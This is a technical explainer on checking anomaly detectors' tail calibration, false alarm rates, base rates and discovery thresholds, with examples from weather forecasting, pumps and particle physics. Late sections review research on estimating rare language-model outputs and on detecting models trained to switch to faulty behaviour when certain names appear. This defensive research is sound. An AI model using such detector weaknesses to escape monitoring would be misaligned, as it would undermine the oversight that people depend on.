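Comparing the sizes of the excesses directly would be less informative than using the excess PIT. Suppose the true tail probability falls as x^−2 and the model's falls as x^−3. Beyond a threshold of 1,000, the chance that an excess is smaller than 1 is 0.2 per cent in reality and 0.3 per cent under the model. Both probabilities approach zero as the threshold rises, so the difference between them disappears even though the tails are very different. With the excess PIT, 37 per cent of values fall below 0.5 at any threshold, compared with the 50 per cent expected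 if the model were correct.

A single plot can combine the two parts. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows the number of exceedances with an excess PIT of at most u, divided by the predicted number of exceedances. A good tail gives a curve close to the diagonal, and its height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if the curve approaches the diagonal as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome. No finite dataset can establish a limit, and Wessel and colleagues use a version of the definition that applies at one chosen threshold.

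Each part can miss errors that the other detects. If a model's tail probabilities are all five times too low, the excess PIT values are still uniform, because the factor of five cancels. For the opposite case, suppose a pump spends half its time under light load, with a standard deviation of 1, and half under heavy load, with a standard deviation of 3. A model has the correct distribution for each load but picks one at random for each reading. Its average predicted rate is right at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all readings beyond 4 come from heavy load, and the model applies the light-load distribution to about half of them, which gives most of that half an excess PIT above 0.9.

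### When counting exceedances is enough

Most anomaly detectors described so far compare every score with the same distribution. Allen and colleagues prove in Proposition 7 that the occurrence ratio is then enough to check tail calibration, because if it approaches 1 as the threshold rises, the excess PIT values also become uniform.

Write O(t) for the occurrence ratio at t with unlimited data, and let t′ be the higher threshold at which the model's tail probability is 1 − u times its value at t. An observation has an excess PIT above u exactly when it exceeds t′. The share of exceedances that do so is therefore

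P(Y > t′)/P(Y > t) = (1 − u) × O(t′)/O(t).

If O is close to 1 at both thresholds, this share is close to 1 − u, as it should be. The operator has to calculate the ratio at several thresholds, because they can't infer its value at higher thresholds from a value of 1 at a lower one.

A detector whose distribution changes with load, temperature or time of day still needs both parts of the check.

### A million clean observations

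Suppose the operator has a million normal readings that played no part in training, and counts how many exceed each of four thresholds.

| Stated false alarm rate | Predicted exceedances | Observed exceedances | Occurrence ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 1.04 to 1.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.7 |
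| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, which suits rare and independent events. At 1 in 100,000, the model is clearly wrong, since an accurate model would produce 25 or more exceedances only about once in 20,000 such checks. The ratio in the last row is higher, but it is much weaker evidence of miscalibration. An accurate model would produce three or more exceedances 8 per cent of the time, and the true rate could be anything from slightly below the stated one to nearly nine times as high. A count of zero would still allow a true rate 3.7 times the stated one.

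Allen and colleagues give a formula for intervals based on a Gaussian approximation, which is adequate for large counts. But if a model predicted one exceedance and three occurred, the formula would give a range from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes impossible negative rates.

The operator should also look at the 25 readings, because fifteen unnoticed faults among a million readings would raise the count from 10 to 25 even if the model were right about normal data. Exceedances may also be dependent. If they come in runs of five, the operator has seen five episodes when the model predicts two. The interval for the ratio then widens to between 0.8 and 5.8, which includes 1, so the apparent error could be due to chance.

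### Simulated forecasters and European rain

Allen and colleagues tested the plots on a million simulated outcomes. Each outcome came from an exponential distribution with its own randomly drawn rate, so that the outcomes as a whole had a power-law tail with ξ = 0.25. An "ideal" forecaster used the true rate each time. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the overall distribution, whatever the rate. An "extremist" forecaster divided the true rate by 1.4, which overstated the probability of large outcomes.

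The first two forecasters' curves followed the diagonal at every threshold, while the extremist's did not. The formulas for these distributions give the extremist an occurrence ratio of 0.42 at the 99th percentile, falling towards 0.26 farther out. The extremist correctly gives each outcome an exponential tail, but its probabilities are still wrong by a factor of up to four.

Allen and colleagues then examined 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snowfall at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts were sets of 51 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Such a set gives zero probability to anything above its largest member, so they also tested a smoothed version. They corrected the forecasts statistically in two other ways, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have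 a heavier tail. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

Both corrected forecasts passed the ordinary PIT check, but the logistic version's tail was much too light. The GEV version's tail was far better, but its average CRPS, the standard accuracy score for such forecasts, was about 1 per cent worse. A forecaster who relied on the PIT histogram and the CRPS would therefore have chosen the logistic version.

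Formal tests at 10 and 15 mm rejected every method except the GEV version, with p-values of practically zero for both occurrence and severity. The GEV version had mixed results. Its p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. These tests assume that the forecasts are independent, but a single storm can bring rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small. That could explain a value of 0.04 more easily than the other methods' near-zero values.

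The same checks have since been applied to machine-learned weather models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses the occurrence ratio and excess PIT histograms for forecasts of record temperatures, because forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about extremes.

### Checking each subgroup

A tail can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated under each operating condition. Suppose the pump spends 90 per cent of its time under light load, where its readings have a standard deviation of 1, and the rest under heavy load, where the standard deviation is 1.5. The detector uses the correct overall distribution, and its threshold gives one false alarm in 10,000 readings. The overall occurrence ratio is exactly 1, but the ratio is about 10 under heavy load and about 0.008 under light load. Nearly every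 false alarm comes from heavy load, and under light load the detector is less sensitive than it could be.

To find errors of this kind, Allen and colleagues group the data by a known variable and repeat the plots in each group. They summarise each plot by the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal. When they split their simulated outcomes into three groups by the underlying rate, the climatological forecaster failed, while the ideal forecaster passed in every group.

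Checking calibration within subgroups requires much more data. If the operator splits a million readings into ten equal groups, a threshold with 10 predicted exceedances overall has only one in each group, so each group's interval is as wide as the one in the last row of the table. The look-elsewhere effect also applies, so one group in 20 falling outside its 95 per cent interval is no cause for alarm.

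Another approach is to model how calibration changes with conditions instead of dividing the data. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) estimates the distribution of PIT values for each set of inputs and uses it to correct the forecast. For example, if 3 per cent of PIT values under heavy load exceed 0.99, the corrected probability of a reading above the forecast's 99th percentile is 3 per cent instead of 1. This method shares information between similar conditions, but its estimates still depend on modelling assumptions where extreme readings are scarce.

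### Rerunning the whole analysis

Counting exceedances works when the detector is fixed before the check. A detector trained on the data it tests has no fixed threshold to count against, and it can fit chance patterns in that data, as in the particle searches. One solution is to repeat the whole procedure, including the training, on data known to contain no anomalies.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, built this into a method called SPARKER. It compares a dataset with an anomaly-free reference set by training a handful of Gaussian bumps to settle where the two differ in density. The p-value for the whole dataset comes from the following procedure:

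1. Resample the reference data to make many anomaly-free datasets of the same size as the one under test.
2. Train the detector afresh on each. The bumps start wide and narrow during training, and the program stores a test statistic at several widths.
3. Turn the statistic at each width into a p-value by ranking it among the anomaly-free datasets, then combine the widths into one number. Half of its weight comes from the smallest p-value and half from the average of their logarithms.
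4. Do the same with the real dataset, and rank its combined number among those from the anomaly-free datasets.

Training also finds chance patterns in the anomaly-free datasets and picks the most striking width there, so the final ranking accounts for both overfitting and the search over widths. According to the paper, fluctuations reduce the test's power but do not make it invalid.

The method still has useful statistical power. In one test, 1 per cent of the photographs in a sample showed striped textures, a class the underlying network had not learned. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, SPARKER detected the difference in 46 per cent of trials, while methods designed to find points far from normal data detected it in fewer than 20 per cent.

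The drawback is that each anomaly-free dataset requires another round of training. The benchmarks used 300 such datasets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/301, or about 2.7 sigma. When Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with artificially generated imitations, they reported a p-value of at most 0.005, or at least 2.6 sigma. The difference may be much more significant, but there were too few reruns to show it. A five-sigma result would take about 3.5 million rounds of training. Collider physicists face the same obstacle with background-only simulations.

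Resampling can't supply cold starts that the reference set lacks, so an ordinary cold start in the real data could count as an anomaly.

### Generating the rare cases

Where researchers can query whatever produces the normal data, such as a simulator, they don't have to wait for rare events. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and corrects for the change with weights:

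P(event) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, and 0 otherwise],

where p is the original distribution. For example, a standard Gaussian exceeds 6 with probability one in a billion. If we draw from a Gaussian centred on 6 instead, half the draws exceed 6, and each gets a weight of exp(18 − 6x). A thousand draws estimate the probability to within about 8 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 150 billion.

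Importance sampling estimates the false alarm rate under the model that generates the samples, which may differ from the real rate. If a simulator of the pump has too light a tail, the estimate will be very precise but wrong. The method can't replace a count of real readings, but it can show what a complicated model predicts in its tail.

This limitation matters less for a language model, because the model's own behaviour is what we want to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often small language models of one, two and four layers would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given random inputs. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they tested how well other methods could estimate those probabilities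 with only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

One group of methods, importance sampling, used the model's gradients to search for inputs that favour the target token. The other extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The main extrapolation method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it doesn't find an actual input that triggers the output.

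That happens often for the rarest tokens, according to Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also criticise the pairing method, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent and the method tends to overestimate rare events in practice. Their own method, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step the program discards the samples that fall short of the next level, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random within the region they have reached. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per step would estimate the one-in-a-billion probability to within about 30 per cent.

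Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations, so they fit a distribution to activation samples. The final estimate therefore depends on the tail of another fitted distribution, and they acknowledge that a mismatch in that tail would bias the estimate.

Parulekar and Liu also question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio. It is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, but it is undefined for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu's replacement stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the two penalties were about equal, splitting beat the pairing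 method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the pairing method could win because it tends to overestimate.

Newer work extends these methods to larger models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw only from the original model, but use its internal representations to repeatedly shift effort towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, including some with modern large models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out a general framework for producing and studying such events, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

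### Training for a calibrated tail

A developer who can measure tail miscalibration can also train a model to reduce it. Wessel and colleagues, whose study of UK wind forecasts came up earlier, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = average CRPS + γ × TMCB.

To calculate the tail miscalibration TMCB, Wessel and colleagues sort the excess PIT values, multiply each by the occurrence ratio, and average how far the results are from the evenly spaced values they should equal. If the predicted severities are perfect but extremes occur 2.5 times as often as predicted, TMCB is 0.75. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, which has to cover both how often extremes occur and how severe they are. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the severities, the excess PIT values became more uniform but every other measure got much worse.

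The need for such a correction is clearest in their neural networks. They trained the same network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly equal CRPS and equally good PIT histograms, but their tails ranged from reasonably calibrated to badly wrong. A developer who trained one network and checked only its CRPS and PIT histogram could not have told how well calibrated its tails were.

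The study defined an extreme as a wind above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile across 124 stations. The table shows how calibration and accuracy on later data changed when γ was 5. It also includes a second approach that adds a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the score above 12.5 metres per second. The figures for the neural networks and generative models come from averages over 100 versions.

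| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple parametric | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.77% worse |
| Simple parametric | Weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.11% worse |
| Generative | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 0.98% worse |
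| Generative | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.15% worse |

The simple model's overall calibration was good to begin with, so despite the 187 per cent deterioration, the tail improved by more in absolute terms than the rest worsened. The tail penalty helped the neural networks little on average because it improved the versions with bad tails but slightly harmed some that were already good. However, it made the tails of the 100 versions much more alike.

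On these figures, the weighted CRPS looks better than the tail penalty because it achieved most of the penalty's improvement, or more, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the same γ doesn't give both terms the same strength, so a weaker tail penalty might have compared more favourably.

A simulated example shows why there is a trade-off. Wessel and colleagues mixed two flawed forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the other exactly right in the tail but too wide below it. Maximum likelihood gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72, and that mixture was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Penalizing overall miscalibration pushed the weight towards 1, while penalizing tail miscalibration pushed it towards 0. No mixture of the two could be calibrated both overall and in the tail. If the model family had contained the true distribution, either penalty would have been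 zero for that distribution, and with enough data, adding it would not have worsened the fit.

Wessel and colleagues wanted to use higher thresholds but had too few observations above them. The penalty is calculated from training observations that exceed the threshold. A set of 50,000 pump readings would usually contain none above a threshold set for one false alarm in a million.

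## How anomalous must a signal be before it is reported?

Whoever acts on an alarm needs to know the probability that the reading is a real anomaly. That probability depends on both the p-value and the base rate, which is the share of all readings that are anomalous.

### From a false alarm rate to the odds that a flag is real

Let π be the base rate, w the detector's power and α its actual false alarm rate. Out of all readings, a share πw are anomalies that raise a flag, and a share (1 − π)α are normal readings that do. The probability that a flag is real is therefore

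P(real | flag) = πw / [πw + (1 − π)α].

Suppose one reading in 100,000 is anomalous and the detector catches 80 per cent of anomalies. A million readings then contain about ten anomalies, and the detector flags eight of them. If the false alarm rate is one in a million, the detector also flags about one normal reading, so 89 per cent of flags are correct. If the rate is actually one in 10,000, it flags about 100 normal readings, and only 7 per cent of flags are correct.

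The odds that a flag is real are πw/[(1 − π)α], so a false alarm rate ten times the stated one divides the odds by ten. The table shows the effect on the earlier pump model, whose width was wrong by a tenth, assuming 80 per cent power at every threshold.

| Stated false alarm rate | Actual false alarm rate | Share of flags real, using the stated rate | Share of flags real, using the actual rate |
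|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 13 | 0.016 per cent | 0.011 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 7.4 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 115,000 | 89 per cent | 48 per cent |

With a 5 per cent threshold, the actual rate of false flags is 50 per cent higher than the stated one, but this hardly matters. False flags outnumber real ones by thousands to one either way, so nobody would report a flag without checking it. With a one-in-a-million threshold, the same error in the model lowers the probability that a flag is real from very high to about 50 per cent.

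Overestimating the base rate tenfold does the same damage, and nobody has records of how often a new kind of fault occurs. Particle physicists usually describe a classifier by its power and false alarm rate, which don't depend on the base rate. Grosso and colleagues give the example of classifiers that pick out jets containing b quarks. When CERN's LEP collider ran at higher energies, a larger share of the same classifier's flags could be false, simply because such jets were rarer.

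*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to computer security. In its example, a small network logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent are real. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100 to 70 per cent at the stricter false alarm rate reduces the share of real alarms only from about 66 to 58 per cent.

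The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for this scenario, even though he used their most favorable published figures. However, he found only one suitable evaluation of anomaly detectors, and the base rate was his own assumption. He also acknowledged that someone using a stolen account might affect far more than ten records. No experiments had tested how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on industrial plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

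### Weighing false reports against missed anomalies

How probable an anomaly has to be before it is worth reporting depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of a false report and M the cost of missing an anomaly. If a reading has probability P of being an anomaly, reporting it costs (1 − P)F on average, and ignoring it costs PM. Reporting is cheaper when

P > F/(F + M).

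If missing a fault is nine times as bad as making a false report, the operator should report any reading with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a fault. If a false report is 99 times as bad as a miss, the operator should report a reading only when that chance exceeds 99 per cent.

P has to be the probability for that particular score. A reading that only just passes the threshold is less likely to be real than the average flag. Let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be the densities of the score s among normal readings and anomalies. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an anomaly at score s are πf₁(s)/[(1 − π)f₀(s)], so the operator should report when

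f₁(s)/f₀(s) > [(1 − π)/π] × (F/M).

For example, suppose normal pump readings follow a standard Gaussian, and one reading in 100,000 comes from a worn bearing, whose readings follow a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. For a reading s, the log-likelihood ratio of worn to normal is then 6s − 18. If a miss and a false report are equally bad, the best threshold is 4.92. It falls to 4.54 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false report, and rises to 5.30 if a false report is ten times as bad as a miss.

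If the normal readings actually have a standard deviation of 1.1, the best threshold for equal costs is 5.31. A ten per cent error in the standard deviation therefore moves the threshold about as far as a tenfold error in the costs. Keeping the threshold at 4.92 would raise the average cost of errors by about two thirds. The tail may therefore need to be estimated more precisely than the costs.

False alarms do little harm in some anomaly detectors. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two that help decide, within microseconds, which collisions to keep at the Large Hadron Collider's CMS experiment. A false alarm only takes up capacity, whereas a discarded collision can't be recovered. Keeping a collision for later study also isn't a claim that it is new physics. The two detectors selected more than four billion collisions in 2024,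 and the collisions that no other rule would have kept made up less than 1 per cent of the total rate at that stage.

The operator can also check a flag before reporting it. Suppose 1 in 100,000 readings is a real anomaly, and a detector flags 80 per cent of these and 1 in 10,000 normal readings. Only 7 per cent of its flags are then real. If an independent check passes 80 per cent of the real anomalies and 1 per cent of the false alarms, 86 per cent of the flags that pass are real. But if a cold start caused the false alarm, a second reading a minute later would probably be unusual too, so it would not be an independent check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

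Grosso and colleagues likewise see anomaly detection as a way to screen for candidates rather than make discoveries. They recommend following up a candidate with a search for that specific signal in new data.

### Choosing a shortlist

When an operator reports several readings at once, a natural goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for m readings and a chosen limit q:

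1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the k readings with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the p-values of ten readings are 0.002, 0.011, 0.034, 0.038 and six values above 0.2, and q is 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth doesn't, so the operator reports all four. To keep the chance of any false report below 10 per cent, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.01, so the operator would report only one reading.

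The procedure works because a p-value threshold of t lets through at most about mt normal readings. If k readings pass, the share of false alarms among them is at most about mt/k, and step 2 keeps this at or below q. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively dependent ones. Bates and colleagues showed that it also holds for conformal p-values that share a calibration set. For any other dependence, the operator can divide the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 14 for a million readings.

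Grosso and colleagues say that the right kind of error control depends on the stage of the analysis. Physicists can tolerate some false events when selecting events for further study, because they measure and correct for them in later steps, but they want to avoid any false report when announcing a discovery.

The procedure needs very small p-values when the shortlist is short, but n calibration readings can't give a conformal p-value below 1/(n + 1). To report k of m readings, the operator therefore needs

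1/(n + 1) ≤ kq/m, or n ≥ m/(kq) − 1.

Reporting ten out of a million readings at q = 0.1 takes about a million calibration readings. Reporting just one takes ten million.

With only 50,000 calibration readings, the procedure reports either nothing or at least 200 of the million readings, so even ten pumps shaking apart would not trigger a report. This is reasonable if the operator knows only the ranks. About 20 normal readings in a million will score higher than every calibration reading by chance. Ten real faults would bring the total to about 30, two thirds of them false alarms.

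### Bounds that hold for any shortlist

The false discovery rate is an average, so a particular shortlist may contain a much larger share of false alarms. Suppose the operator has a million calibration readings and a million new ones, including ten faults that outscore everything else, and reports every new reading that outscores the whole calibration set. On average, the list will contain one false alarm, and the expected share of false reports is about 8 per cent. But there is a one-in-four chance of at least two false alarms and a 3 per cent chance of at least five, in which case false alarms make up a third or more of the list.

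The guarantee also assumes that the operator chose q before seeing the data. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) removes both limitations with an upper bound on the share of false reports that holds, with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent, for every threshold at once.

The method works because the joint distribution of the p-values of normal readings depends only on ranks, not on the detector or the data, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. For each simulated set of p-values, the computer records the share below each possible threshold. It then finds a curve that stays above the recorded shares at all thresholds in 90 per cent of simulations. Multiplying the curve's height at the chosen threshold by the number of new readings gives a bound on the number of false alarms. Dividing that bound by the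 number of reports gives a bound on the share of reports that are false.

Two adjustments tighten the bound on false alarms. The first uses the fact that adding five readings to a shortlist can add at most five false alarms. The second uses the p-values to limit how many of the new readings can be normal, because normal readings produce more large p-values than anomalies do.

Song and colleagues tested the bound with 1,000 calibration readings and 1,000 new ones, a tenth of them anomalies. The bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 trials, against a target of 90. In a drug discovery example, an analyst started with q at 5 per cent and raised it in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5 per cent of the samples. The actual share of false reports exceeded the final value of q but not the bound.

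The bound can be loose, especially for short lists. In the example with a million calibration readings, a 90 per cent guarantee at that one threshold has to allow for three false alarms in a list of 11, or 27 per cent. Covering all thresholds usually loosens the bound further. Song and colleagues also add a random fraction to each rank, which puts some p-values below 1/(n + 1) but adds no information about the tail. They leave changes between the calibration data and the new data to future work.

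### Where five sigma came from

Particle physicists usually call a result a discovery if its significance is at least five sigma. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) notes that journals are reluctant to let authors use the word for anything less. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that three sigma counts as "evidence" and calls the choice of five arbitrary but useful.

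The five-sigma convention began as a rough correction for looking in many places. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Among that many, chance alone would produce a four-sigma bump about three times a year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat anything below about five sigma as a reason to repeat the experiment.

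A program called GAME showed how easily physicists could mistake chance for a discovery. It mixed a real histogram with 100 others simulated without any new particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including the real histogram of his own data.

Physicists still disagree about what the threshold protects against. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) lists several reasons for it, including past false claims, underestimated systematic errors and the embarrassment of withdrawing a discovery, but calls them "not very convincing". But *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives doubt about the statistical model as a reason for the high threshold. If systematic errors have made the standard deviation wrong by a factor of several, a three-sigma effect may not be real. Grosso and colleagues say that the serious consequences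 of a false discovery were part of the original motivation. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) warns that some physicists apply the rule without much thought because they don't know its history.

Under the base-rate formula, a signal is more likely to be real if the particle was plausible before the search. If a search has 80 per cent power and the particle has a one-in-1,000 chance of existing, a result that passes five sigma is 99.96 per cent likely to be real. With a one-in-a-million chance, it is 74 per cent likely to be real. Grosso and colleagues therefore see a case for a lower threshold when established theory predicts a process, such as the production of pairs of Higgs bosons.

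These figures are also correct only if the background model is accurate. If physicists have underestimated the background's standard deviation by half, a five-sigma excess is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 3.5 million. No sigma threshold would have ruled out the 46-sigma artefact described earlier.

Physicists usually apply the five-sigma threshold to the local significance, before correcting for the number of places they searched. Trials factors of several hundred are common, and they can reduce a local significance of five sigma to a global one of between three and four. Grosso and colleagues argue for applying the threshold to the global significance of each analysis. Its strictness would then allow for what the correction leaves out, such as all the other searches at the same laboratory.

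### How ATLAS and CMS reported their searches

Both large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have used learned anomaly detectors to look for heavy particles that decay into two jets. CMS used five methods. Each kept the 1 per cent of events with the highest anomaly scores, then scanned their dijet masses for a bump. Vami gives the largest local excess for four of the methods:

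| Method | Local significance | Mass of the bump |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE-QR | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |

The other two methods compared, TNT and CWoLa Hunting, found nothing above 1.5 sigma. CMS reported no significant excess, since nothing exceeded three sigma. Correcting for the number of places searched could only have made the excesses less significant. If the search had covered 100 independent places, for instance, chance would produce at least one excess of 2.9 sigma about 17 per cent of the time. The two excesses at 2.3 TeV also don't independently confirm each other, because CATHODE and CATHODE-b, a variant that also uses information about b quarks, share data and most of their method.

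CMS estimates the background by fitting a smooth curve to the masses of the selected events, so its search doesn't depend on the anomaly detector flagging exactly 1 per cent of the background. But the share of background selected has to vary smoothly with mass, or the selection could create a bump. VAE-QR addresses this by letting the threshold vary with mass.

CMS also tested whether the methods could detect a signal by adding simulated signals of different strengths to simulated background and repeating the whole analysis, including the training. Every method was more sensitive than a search without anomaly detection, but less sensitive than one designed for the specific signal. In real data, a similar method found top quarks without using labels, at a nominal significance above ten sigma.

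*Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) reported no significant excess between 1.8 and 8.2 TeV. That search could use only features that were nearly independent of the dijet mass, which limited the kinds of particle it could find. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) used two methods that correct for changes in the background with mass, so the detector could use more features. The two methods, three sets of features and seven mass regions gave 42 combinations, many of which shared data. ATLAS again found no significant local excess. It tested the procedure on simulated background and other validation samples, and injected signals into the data to measure the search's sensitivity.

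### Anomalies inside language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) tested whether a language model's internal activations can reveal when it is behaving unusually. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They then trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, and tested whether they could recognise the faulty behaviour on harder questions with new names.

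The best detector, which also trained on unlabelled test data, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the detectors that saw only trusted data all had average AUROCs below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

These are ranking results, so they don't give the false alarm rate at any usable threshold. If normal and anomalous scores followed Gaussians of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would detect 43 per cent of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 6 per cent at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one prompt in 1,000 were anomalous, about 4 per cent of flagged prompts would be anomalies at the looser threshold and 37 per cent at the stricter one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real scores may have very different tails.

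Moving from easy to hard questions could also make false alarms more common without changing the AUROC. Both the normal and the anomalous test questions were hard, so if hard questions got higher anomaly scores than easy ones, the ranking within the test set could stay the same, but a threshold set on the easy questions would flag far too many normal answers. In a set of science questions, the researchers unintentionally made more than 99 per cent of the correct labels "true" in the easy part and more than 99 per cent "false" in the hard part.

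Johnston and colleagues think the detectors may be useful when little is at stake. For high-stakes uses, they say both the detectors and the way researchers evaluate them probably need to improve.

### What to include in a report

Suppose a pump reading has a higher anomaly score than all 50,000 readings in the calibration set. The operator could report a p-value of 1 in 50,001, along with the size of the calibration set and how closely the operating conditions in that set match the current ones. If the operator checks one reading a minute, about ten normal readings a year will score this high, so the report should also give the number of readings checked.

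If the operator uses a fitted tail to get a smaller p-value, the report should include that fact and a range of plausible p-values. For example, if plausible fits give p-values from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 400,000, the expected number of normal readings this extreme is between 0.02 and 1.3 a year. A rate of 0.02 a year would justify stopping the pump much sooner than a rate of 1.3.

Every reading counts as a look, and so does every detector, set of features and threshold the operator tried. Grosso and colleagues say that a global p-value is incomplete unless the analyst states which places it covers. A three-sigma excess may be notable to a student who ran one search but unremarkable to the head of an experiment that ran hundreds.

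The report should then give the results of two tests of the whole procedure. The first test uses clean data that was not used in training or calibration, and the report should state how many flags the operator expected and how many occurred, at thresholds as strict as the data allow. The second uses data with injected anomalies, and the report should state what kinds the operator added, how strong they were and what share the detector caught at the threshold actually used. Readers can then combine these figures with their own base rates and their own judgment of how harmful false alarms and missed anomalies are.
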